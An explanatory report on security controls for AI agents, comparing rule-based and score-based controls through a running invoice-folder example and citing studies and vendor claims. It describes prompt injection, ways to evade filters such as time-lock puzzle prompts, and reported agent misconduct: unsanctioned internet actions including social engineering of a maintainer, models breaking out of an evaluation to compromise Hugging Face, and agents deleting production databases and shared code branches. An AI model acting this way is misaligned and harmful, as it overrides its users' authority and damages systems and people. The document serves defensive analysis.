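# Probabilistic and deterministic controls for AI agents in production

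## The dispute over how to control AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as sending an email, moving a file or changing a database record. Security vendors and analysts disagree about how companies should stop agents from doing harm with the access they are given. Some sell or recommend software that infers what an agent or its user is trying to do, or that detects when an agent departs from its usual behavior. Others want fixed rules, enforced outside the model, that always give the same result for the same input.

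Organizations also differ in how they handle agents that exceed their assigned task. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about this in January. Only 11% reported blocking the action automatically, while 38% hold it until someone approves it and 24% just record it, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*.

### How a request becomes an action

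The model in an agent only produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. The software first gives the model the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), the user's request, and a description of each available tool. If the model responds with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the software runs the function with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside systems. A company can route those calls through a gateway, a proxy that inspects each one.

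A tool call is only a proposal until the surrounding software runs it, so something other than the model can refuse it first. A weakness of the loop is that whatever a tool returns, such as the contents of an invoice, enters the model's input as text, just as the user's request did.

Controls can sit at five places along this path. A filter can screen the input before the model processes it. Training and the system prompt shape what the model tends to generate. A checker can compare a proposed function call and its arguments with a policy before the call runs. File permissions, credentials and network rules in the operating environment limit what any call can reach. Analysts or software can look for trouble in the logs afterwards and perhaps halt the session before its next step. SC Media's *Where control exists in AI systems* adds the approval of use cases and the provenance of content,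 which concern the organisation more than the running agent.

### The invoice folder

Suppose an agent has tools to list, read, move and delete files and to send mail. A user in the accounts department tells it to email finance the week's supplier invoice total and then tidy the folder. One of the invoices contains an instruction to send the company's ledger to an outside address. The agent can open the ledger with its file tools.

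If the agent mails the ledger out, the cause is *prompt injection*, which is text placed in data the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. "Tidy" the folder could mean sorting the invoices into subfolders, but the agent could also read it as "delete". If it deletes invoices the user wanted to keep, that is *overreach*, an action beyond what the user authorised, taken without any attacker involved.

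*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a social engineering campaign aimed at a project maintainer. No agent had to escape its test environment to do this. Bhushan argues that the agents' capability was broader than their intended authority, which is also true of a file tool that can delete files when the user only wanted them sorted.

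The deletion may also be an *in-policy harm*, a harmful action that every rule permits. An agent needs some permissions on the folder to tidy it, and if the company's rules include deletion among them, deleting the invoices breaks no rule.

*Intent* is what a person wants done, including limits they leave unsaid. The user never mentioned keeping the invoices, and hardly anyone would. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that agents might not grasp policy boundaries that nobody has stated. The aim the agent pursues is better called its *goal*. After the agent processes the poisoned invoice, its goal may include mailing out the ledger, even though the user's intent has not changed. Much of the vendors' literature uses "intent" for both, so it helps to check whose intent each claim refers to.

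### Rules, scores and errors

A *deterministic control* is a rule outside the model that always produces the same result for the same action and state. One example is "This agent may send mail only to company addresses." The state can include the agent's history, so a rule might forbid outside mail once the agent has opened a confidential file. The same tool call would then be blocked even if it was allowed before the file was opened. AWS tells public-sector customers that such controls "do not change based on what the model thinks."

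A rule is no protection if an agent can get round it. Security engineers call a small trusted component that checks every action before it runs, and cannot be bypassed, a *reference monitor*. *AI Invariants Part 1*, from the security analyst firm Securosis, sets a similar requirement for what it calls security invariants, which apply to everyone, including founders, and exceptions have to work inside them. Rules can also be much more specific than whether an agent may send mail. A *task-bound capability* is a permission issued for one task and limited to the arguments that task needs, such as permission to send one message to the finance address. *Information-flow control* labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. Under such rules, an agent cannot send a ledger labelled confidential to an outsider, whatever led the agent to attach it.

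A *probabilistic control* bases its verdict on a learned or statistical score, so it has an error rate. Many are *classifiers*, trained models that sort inputs or actions into classes such as allow and block. Others compare an agent's new activity with a *baseline*, a statistical record of its normal activity. A baseline consists of *behavioural proxies*, observable features such as the files an agent accesses or the hosts it contacts. Security teams use these proxies in place of intent, which they cannot observe.

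A deterministic control gives the same result every time for the same input, but that result can be wrong. For example, a rule that lets an agent delete any file in a folder will let it delete every invoice there, even if the user wanted the invoices kept. The advantage for the company is that somebody can read the rule beforehand and work out what it will permit.

Switching off a classifier's randomness does not turn it into a rule. Language models usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw, but an engineer can make the model always take the most likely word. A10 Networks, a security vendor, contrasts a policy engine, which runs fixed logic, with a model, which still interprets context through statistical patterns however tightly someone locks it down. With its randomness off, the classifier may give the same verdict on the same invoice every time. But it is still judging which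 side of a learned boundary the text falls on, so an attacker who rewords the invoice may change the verdict.

Comparing such controls requires at least two error measures. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions that a control blocks or flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are unacceptable, and a control blocks 8 of those 10 along with 20 of the other 990. Its false negative rate is 20% and its false positive rate is about 2%. Even at that low false positive rate, 20 of the control's 28 blocks stop legitimate work.

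For attacks, researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or episodes that end in an unauthorised action. A rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. At 2% per attempt, fifty independent attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). An *adaptive attacker*, who changes the attack in response to the defence, may succeed more often than that. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka argues that controls on model behaviour lower the rate of bad outcomes but never bring it to zero, whereas an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. Shashanka is chief scientist at Concentric AI, a data-security vendor that stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the point about unreadable files holds regardless.

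### Who argues for what

At the RSA security conference in March 2026, Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, argued against trying to read agents' intent. "Observing actual kinetic actions is a structured, solvable problem," he told VentureBeat (2026). "Intent is not." He reasoned that language by its nature allows people to deceive, so no analysis of language can settle the intent behind it. A day earlier, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had disclosed two incidents with agents at Fortune 50 companies. In TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026), Zaitsev said that an agent's intent to contact an untrusted server is not yet a problem, and that what matters is whether the company allows the connection. He recommended endpoint detection and response, software sold by CrowdStrike that tracks and can block what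 programs do on a machine.

This argument has a gap, because observing an action is different from judging it. The record of a deleted invoice looks the same whether or not the user wanted the deletion, so Zaitsev needs some other basis for judging it. According to VentureBeat, his method identifies which file changed, which process changed it and which agent started the process, then compares this with a baseline of normal activity. CrowdStrike (2026) has since announced a product that learns each agent's normal behaviour and flags deviations even when the agent has violated no policy. The company also still refers to intent, and one of its product pages promises that CrowdStrike analysts will "assess intent". Kurtz, too, relied on intent when he discussed how OpenAI models that had broken out of an evaluation compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest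 AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports that he credited the agents' intent, not any defence, with sparing Hugging Face worse damage.

*Beyond Authorization*, from Zenity, which sells intent-aware detection, illustrates the limits of permissions with an agent that can read customer records and send email. The same access serves an analyst summarising sales, an attacker stealing the records and a model that mistakenly mails a contract to the wrong person. Zenity therefore proposes to examine what the user's message requests (input intent) and what the agent's chain of tool calls adds up to (execution intent). This is a good argument against broad permissions but a weaker one against narrow ones, since a mail tool that reaches only approved addresses would stop the theft by email without anyone inferring a purpose. Narrow permissions help less with the invoice folder, because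 one delete function in one folder can serve both the wanted and the unwanted reading of "tidy". Zenity acknowledges that it has trouble deciding how much drift from the request is meaningful, and it calls anomaly detection across a whole enterprise an unsolved false-positive problem.

Radware goes further and asks companies to move "from rule enforcement to intent validation". Its sales page *Why AI Guardrails Are Not Enough for Autonomous Agents* describes an email-summarising agent that obeys a hidden instruction, opens internal documents and calls outside endpoints, all without violating a policy. The agent stays within policy only because someone decided to let an email summariser send data to arbitrary outside endpoints.

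Lasso's product Intent Deputy first checks whether an action fits the user's stated objective (a user who asks for a code push should not get a PDF export), then compares behavior with a baseline for the user, the agent and the application. Lasso's *Introducing Intent Security* claims a false positive rate "as low as" 0.07%, but the company names no test set and gives no false negative rate alongside it. The false positive rate means little alone, because a control that allows every action has a false positive rate of zero.

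Darktrace, which sells behavioural detection, takes a more moderate position. Carignan (2026), in *When Guardrails Break*, keeps identity controls and least privilege as foundations but argues that deterministic controls cannot fully secure non-deterministic systems, because such controls assume predictable behaviour. This confuses the predictability of the control with that of the agent. A rule against outside mail has a predictable verdict, and it stops unpredictable agents as well as predictable ones. Carignan is right that unpredictability makes the rules harder to write, since an agent may pursue a legitimate goal by a method nobody thought to forbid. She also concedes that intent affects the investigation but not the need to stop the damage. By November 2026 Darktrace was calling deterministic controls "the right foundation" and offering learned baselines as a way to verify that they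 work.

The research firm Forrester treats intent as a separate security domain. Its *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* defines agentic intent as the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints and the path the agent selects over time, and states that "a prompt is not intent." Forrester divides intent into five layers, which fit the invoice case well enough: the maker designed an assistant for files and mail; the organisation deployed it to save clerical time; the clerk's role covers invoice totals but not releasing the ledger; the user wants a total sent and a folder put in order; and the agent selects a path, which might include deletion. Any of the five can diverge from the others. Forrester wants security teams to examine goals, delegation, reasoning, tool calls, data movement and outcomes together. It sells the full method to clients, and the published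 summary does not explain how to use this evidence to judge a single tool call.

On the other side, AWS wants deterministic controls outside the agent, which it calls the security box, to govern which tools the agent can use, which operations it can perform and which data it can reach. A developer can instruct a model to respect a boundary, but an injected instruction may override the developer's, and the model can't reliably enforce the boundary itself. AWS sells an implementation of the box called AgentCore. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same view in guidance that Help Net Security summarises in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. "The model is never the control," they write. They mainly recommend default-deny at the tool call, so that the policy engine refuses any call that no rule expressly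 allows. This check still works when the prompt is poisoned and the model misbehaves.

*Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* (Ewing, 2026) states the strict position that guardrails are guesses and real security needs rigid rules. Peter Vincent, technology chief of the agent-security platform Outerlimit, expresses a related scepticism in *The key to agentic security*. He argues that supervising what an agent appears to intend is not enough, partly because the reasoning a model displays does not always reflect how it reached its answer. He also writes that "you cannot block what you cannot enumerate". He is referring to filters for dangerous concepts, but the remark is also a fair objection to any rulebook that lists forbidden actions. Default-deny avoids this problem by listing permitted actions instead, though someone must then know which actions to permit.

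AWS goes too far when it says that model manipulation cannot bypass its external controls. That is true of correctly built controls, but real ones have flaws. Bhushan contrasts the British tests, where the environment worked as designed, with OpenAI's account of its own evaluations, in which models circumvented isolation controls and exploited shared infrastructure. A reference monitor is defined as a control that cannot be bypassed, but engineers have to achieve that property.

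### Two questions in one dispute

The argument conflates two separate questions, which makes these positions look like two camps. The first is whether a control checks text (prompts, documents, the model's stated reasoning) or actions (tool calls, file changes, connections). The second is whether its verdict comes from a rule or a score.

| | Verdict by rule | Verdict by score |
|---|---|---|
| **Examines text** | AWS's formal checks of model output | AWS's prompt classifiers; Zenity on input intent; Lasso's alignment check and Forrester's intent analysis, which both need the actions as well |
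| **Examines actions** | AWS's security box; default-deny as Rittenhouse and Johnson describe it; Ewing's rigid rules; Zaitsev's question of what the company allows | CrowdStrike's and Darktrace's baselines; Lasso's baselines; Zenity on execution intent; Radware's deviation detection; AWS's threat detection |

Zaitsev's argument is about what to monitor (the rows). If he is right that a company cannot determine intent from language, it should watch actions, but it could still judge those actions by rule or by score. His employer does both. AWS's argument against relying on the model is about how to judge (the columns).

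Sorted this way, some opponents have similar approaches. Radware says that security must understand intent and CrowdStrike's Zaitsev says that it cannot, but both companies monitor what agents do and flag departures from a learned norm. Radware and Zaitsev also both object that text filters miss whatever happens between prompts. The companies differ mainly in what they call a departure from the norm. Radware describes it as a sign of hijacked intent, and CrowdStrike describes it as abnormal behaviour.

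AWS appears in all four cells. Besides the security box, it sells small classifiers that inspect prompts for injection and a tool that checks model output against a formal description of a subject. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse says that static detection rules designed for human activity cannot keep up with agents. He calls for "living baselines" and recommends GuardDuty, an AWS threat-detection service. This is consistent with what he and Johnson wrote, provided that the baseline is used to raise alarms and the rule to make the decision. AWS also accepts that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed constraints. Forrester already leans towards probabilistic controls. In *Introducing AEGIS*, which presents its framework for securing agents, it tells security leaders to shift from "block or allow" to "probability of success".

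### Three layers in the market

*Runtime Security for AI Agents*, a study by He, Place and Ram published by Software Analyst Cyber Research, sorts the products into three layers. The first, deterministic governance, is a policy engine that defines what an agent can access, and every vendor in the study has built one. The second, behavioural analysis, records what an agent is doing, builds a baseline and produces signals such as a risk score, but it need not block anything. The third, non-deterministic governance, uses those signals to make decisions. The system evaluates the agent's purpose when it makes a request and grants or withholds access accordingly, or it pauses the session for a human when the risk score rises.

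The study recommends building all three layers. A policy engine that evaluates each call in isolation cannot tell whether an agent is deleting data because the user ordered a clean-up or because someone hijacked the agent mid-conversation. The researchers worked with 15 vendors, several of which sell the upper layers, which should temper confidence in the recommendation. Even so, the study accepts that leaving out the third layer "can be a deliberate architectural decision". False positives in that layer block legitimate work and erode trust in the system, while false negatives make a company feel safer than it is. Some vendors have therefore chosen to keep decisions simple and predictable and to accept that they will miss some things. The study calls this reasonable, particularly for organisations that have only begun to deploy agents, and suggests that such organisations may do better with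 good monitoring whose recommendations people review.

The vendors that do build the third layer need evidence of the agent's purpose. Cyata, now part of the security company Check Point, makes the agent justify its use of a tool, and a second "guardian" agent evaluates the justification. In the invoice case, that justification would come from the same model that had just read the attacker's text. Apono requires agents to declare their intent before acting and issues credentials to match. As He and colleagues observe, Apono's intent analyser is itself an agent and brings some of the unpredictability it is meant to govern. Apono lists translating an agent's declared intent into fixed, enforceable permissions as an open problem.

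## Why a prompt does not settle what its author intends

The prompt is usually the only record of what a user wants, so anyone judging an agent's actions against the user's intent has to start there. It is a poor record for four reasons. The same words can express different wishes, and they do not show whether the person was entitled to make the request. The model also processes them together with text from strangers, and its training makes a correct interpretation likely but not guaranteed. Better models will help with only some of these problems.

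### The same words fit different intentions

Suppose an employee asks an agent to list everyone who can approve a payment without a second signature. An auditor might ask this to close a gap in the company's controls, and a fraudster might ask it to exploit that gap. If both type the same sentence, a filter that receives only the sentence cannot tell them apart. If one in a thousand people who send it is a fraudster, the most accurate filter lets everyone through, with an error rate of 0.1% but a false negative rate of 100%. More generally, if a share *q* of the people who send a given text mean harm, no judgement based on that text alone can have an error rate below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Training cannot lower this minimum, but extra information can, such as the sender's job or earlier requests.

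Honest users create a similar problem by leaving out details. Suppose the clerk who told the agent to tidy the invoice folder has often emptied it once finance has the total, as old logs show. The agent might then estimate a 60% chance that "tidy" means deleting the invoices, a 30% chance that it means sorting them by supplier, and a 10% chance that it means moving them to an archive. In this example, the clerk would need five minutes to correct a wrong sort or move, 500 minutes to get deleted invoices back from suppliers, and one minute to answer a question.

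| What the agent does | Chance that the clerk wanted something else | Cost of that mistake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the invoices | 40% | 500 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Sorts them by supplier | 70% | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Moves them to an archive | 90% | 5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Asks first | – | – | 1 minute |

The clerk most likely wanted deletion, but deleting is by far the worst choice. The agent would need to be about 99% sure that the clerk wanted it before deleting became a better choice than sorting. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one mistake does far more harm than the others. The harm also depends on whether the file tool moves deleted files to a recycle bin, which the prompt does not mention. If it does, the clerk might undo a wrong deletion in five minutes too. Deleting would then lose two minutes on average, which is less than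 sorting but still more than asking.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents become more careful when mistakes have worse consequences. They built 69 routine IT operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one where nobody could undo a mistake. The correct action for each task was the same in every version. Five pairings of a model with agent software worked through the 2,208 prompts with no human confirmation.

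The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, so the prospect of irreversible damage made almost no difference. Vague targets did much more harm. When the agents acted, they did exactly what was intended in 67.9% of runs if the instruction named a unique target, but in only 8.6% if it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs overstepped a boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the figure is 27–46%. Two of the three models were small, and requiring confirmation would catch some of these mistakes.

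Agents do even worse with limits that the user never states. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, along with versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four kinds of agent software, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents respected the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, 46.6% when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were missing. The last figure shows how rarely agents guessed limits that nobody had told them about, not how often they disobeyed. Because the tasks deliberately included tools that reached protected information, it is also not an estimate of how often agents overreach at work. Still, a clerk who doesn't tell an agent to keep the originals is relying on it to guess that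 limit.

### Permission depends on facts outside the prompt

Sometimes an agent should refuse even a clear instruction. If a clerk tells it to "delete every invoice older than seven years", there is little doubt about what the clerk wants. But whether the agent should do it depends on facts the instruction doesn't include: whether a clerk is allowed to delete company records, whether a court case obliges the company to keep them, and whether the folder holds originals or copies.

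Access-control systems take such facts as separate inputs. In a model published by NIST, the US standards agency, a decision requires knowing who is asking, what action they want, which object it affects, and the circumstances. Ji and colleagues built their variations around the last three, because an instruction can leave each of them unclear. "Delete the old invoices" states an action and loosely identifies the object, but doesn't include who is asking or the circumstances. The clerk could add "I am the finance director", but anyone can type that. Reliable evidence of identity comes from the login session, which is outside the prompt.

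Forrester describes five layers of intent, and the prompt contains only part of one, the user's own. The system prompt may describe the purposes of the maker and the company, the limits of the clerk's role are in the company's directory and access rules, and the agent has not yet chosen its path. Forrester's example is the Hugging Face compromise. According to Forrester, OpenAI's models did not set out to hack a company, but broke in while searching for answers to a benchmark. Anyone who inspected the prompt beforehand would have seen a benchmark task.

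The same instruction can also be safe on one system and dangerous on another. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14–38% of runs, depending on the kind of task, when the task changed one self-contained object. The rates were 60% and 77% for the two kinds of task that went through shared machinery such as traffic routing or alerting, although the researchers treat the 77% figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate. They also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and its backups.

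A company could give the agent better information by adding the clerk's role, the retention policy and the folder's status to the model's input. But the model would still decide what to permit, and those facts would be in the same input as any text from the invoices.

### Instructions and data arrive in one stream

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers using a single lookup table, so "delete" starts out as the same numbers whether the clerk typed it or an attacker hid it in an invoice. Many layers of calculation then update each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it. Developers put markers around the system prompt, the user's messages and the output of tools, and train models to give them different levels of authority. The markers are also tokens, so they influence the calculation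 but do not keep the parts of the input separate.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, devised a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They gave a model a task, some data to apply it to, and a *probe*, an unrelated question with a one-word answer. In one example the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asked for the name of a group of crows. If the probe appears among the instructions, the answer should contain the word "murder". If it appears in the data, the model should treat it as more text to classify, and "murder" should be absent. The score counts only the probes that the model answers when they are instructions:

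separation = (probes answered as instructions but not as data) ÷ (probes answered as instructions)

The separation score measures how many of the probes that a model answers when they are among its instructions it ignores when they are in the data. A model that answers 800 probes among the instructions, and still answers 600 of them in the data, scores 25%. Over 9,160 test items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A prompt telling GPT-4 to ignore instructions in the data raised its score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but similar prompts raised the average of the seven models from outside OpenAI only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Extra training raised their average to 95.5%, but also lowered their success rate on probes they were supposed to answer from 67.8% to 50.0%.

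These models are now old, and the test was hard for them because it put the data in the user's message, which developers train models to follow. Matching words can also exaggerate the problem. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that the expected word may appear inside another word, and that a model may quote a planted instruction without following it.

More recent models resist ordinary injections much better. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the OpenAI models they tested, and in 26% on one small open model. To study how models represent the source of a text internally, the researchers wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise each marker's effect on the model's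 internal state. On new text, the classifiers identified passages written in the style of a user's request as user requests, even inside markers that labelled them as tool output.

This confusion predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An attack designed to exploit it succeeded 56–70% of the time on models that had mostly resisted the ordinary command. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend more on recognising familiar attacks than on tracking where text came from. If so, a low success rate for known injections is weak evidence that new ones will fail. Some small open models do not resist even known injections. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found that two of them proposed the attacker's tool call in 64%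 and 84% of attack episodes, and the larger model had the higher rate.

The problem resembles SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

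In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against carrying this comparison too far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent boundary between instructions and data, because "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, and he thinks language models will remain vulnerable to such tricks. He therefore recommends fixed safeguards on what the system can do, and suggests that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. He is also wary of filters for known bad phrases,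 since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

David C presents permanent vulnerability as likely, and does not claim to prove it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attempt a proof. Suppose that trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, and that someone has to tell from a model's internal numbers which kind a piece of text is. The lowest possible error rate is

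½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two groups of numbers differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even a perfect analyst errs 5% of the time. Single words obviously overlap, since instructions and invoices both use "delete". The deeper layers also reflect context and markers, however, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. In a well-trained model it might be tiny. They have a second argument, which is that no finite amount of training can confirm that a model behaves the same way across every possible encoding of the same request. That rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often the model fails.

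The theorem does not apply to systems that enforce separation by construction, such as a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or a policy engine outside the model that authorises tool calls. The shared stream is therefore a limit of how today's models are built, and a different design could in principle remove it.

### Training optimises an average

Developers first train a model to assign a high probability to the actual next token across an enormous sample of text. They then reward it for answers that people, or other models, rate highly on a sample of requests. In both stages they improve an average over cases:

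average loss = (loss on case 1 + loss on case 2 + … + loss on case *n*) ÷ *n*

A kind of request that makes up one case in 100,000 barely affects this number, so a model can handle it badly and still score well. A request to tidy a folder during a tax investigation may be that rare.

An evaluator who checks only whether the agent finished the job will approve one that broke an unstated limit on the way. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents finished the job in 77.5% of runs when the constraints were missing and in 77.0% when the instructions were complete, so the completion rate barely distinguishes the two groups. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding completion favours the same tendency to act that caused trouble in their tests.

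Attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them from the training sample. If a model misjudges 0.1% of ordinary inputs, an attacker who finds some of those inputs can send only those, and the attack may then succeed close to 100% of the time. Earlier research cited by Ye and colleagues found that human testers routinely got past models with near-perfect safety scores. A classifier in front of the model has the same weakness.

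### What the impossibility proofs establish

Two recent papers prove that certain perfect filters cannot exist. Both are relevant to any plan to judge a request or an answer from its text, though neither is directly about intent.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies *guards*, programs that examine each output of a model and block or pass it. A policy is the set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is *exact* if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. The main theorem is that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given output is forbidden. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can find out whether the policy forbids a string by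 searching for a prompt that produces it, then running the guard on that prompt and string.

An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but the rule "Never output a program that deletes an invoice" is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can apply it correctly to every output. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete an invoice only if the calculation ends. To judge that program, the guard would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

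Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. This guard passes a finite list of common permitted outputs and blocks everything else. However, no general procedure can build such guards for an undecidable policy. The infinitely many errors also arise only if the model has infinitely many possible outputs. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many, and an exact guard exists in principle even if nobody knows how to construct it.

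The same paper shows that a reference monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions. The monitor can refuse to delete an invoice when the program attempts it, so it does not have to predict whether the program will. This works only when the violation is an action that someone can specify. If the agent is allowed to email finance and the harm lies in a false total, the monitor has to judge the email's text. Even a perfectly enforced ban on deletion would still block a clerk who wanted the invoices deleted.

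The other proof concerns filters that are much faster than the model they protect. Companies usually want such filters because running a second large model on every prompt is expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic time-lock puzzle, which anyone can create quickly but which takes a long series of steps to open that nobody can shorten. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, open it and comply. A sufficiently fast filter does not have time to do this, and if such puzzles exist, it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

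The proof uses a model that the researchers designed to open such puzzles, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They have shown that fast prompt filters cannot protect some models, but not that any commercial model is among them or how often filters fail in use. The main theorem does not apply to a filter as slow and capable as the model, though a company using one has to ask why it trusts the filter more than the model. Stronger versions of the result apply to slower filters too, but they require the attacker and the model to share a secret key, or the model to have a public key of its own.

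Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model is too broad for agents. Their theorems are about telling harmful text from harmless text, which a rule that blocks all email to outside addresses never has to do.

### How far better models can help

When instructions were complete and there was no attacker, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested almost always kept within the limits. Models are therefore not necessarily bad at understanding people, and users can avoid many mistakes by stating more of what they want. Agents can also ask, which was the option that caused the least trouble in the folder example.

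Agents vary widely in how often they ask for clarification. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38–45% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own agent software but in only 10.5% in a program called OpenCode, so training does not fully explain the differences. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's software makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, since a missing target suggests an obvious question, but they did not ask more often as the possible damage grew.

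Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering the agents' questions would help. Whenever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with the average result for the complete version of the same task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% for tasks with missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about limits they had no reason to suspect.

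It is not clear that stronger models do better here. The two GPT models in that study had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but on average they ranked fourth and fifth of five when instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. The ranking was the same in estimates that gave agents credit for asking. DeepSeek's Pro model also did worse than its Flash model. Models have become better at resisting familiar injections, but that is a different skill from guessing what a clerk left unsaid.

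Developers can train for that skill. Ji and colleagues propose rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear, and for taking more care before broad or irreversible actions. Agents could also learn common unstated limits, such as that accounts departments generally keep their invoices. But training cannot enable a model to tell which of two people typed an identical sentence, or whether a clerk holds a permission that only the company's records show. Asking the clerk what they want does not establish that permission, because people cannot authorise themselves. And an agent that mistakes an attacker's line in an invoice for the clerk's request may not be uncertain, and so may not ask.

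## Classifiers that judge whether an action fits the request

A prompt leaves out much of what its author wants, but it still limits what they could have meant, and several companies offer classifiers that compare an agent's actions with it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described one in unusual detail. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second language model decides whether to approve each action. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode.

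Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes. In one incident the company logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

### What the classifier receives

Fixed rules settle many actions before they reach the classifier. These rules include the user's own lists of allowed and forbidden commands, a built-in list that lets the agent read and search files, and a rule that lets it edit files inside the project folder. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside tools such as email. Auto mode therefore applies a deterministic control first, then a probabilistic one. Claude Code also suspends any user rule broad enough to let the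 agent run arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python program, because the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

For each remaining action, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed call. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive but false one, for example that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also withholds the results of tool calls because they can contain injected instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot determine where an argument in a tool call came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic's current documentation also lists as inputs the project's file of standing instructions and, before a command that could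 discard unsaved work, a report on whether there is any.

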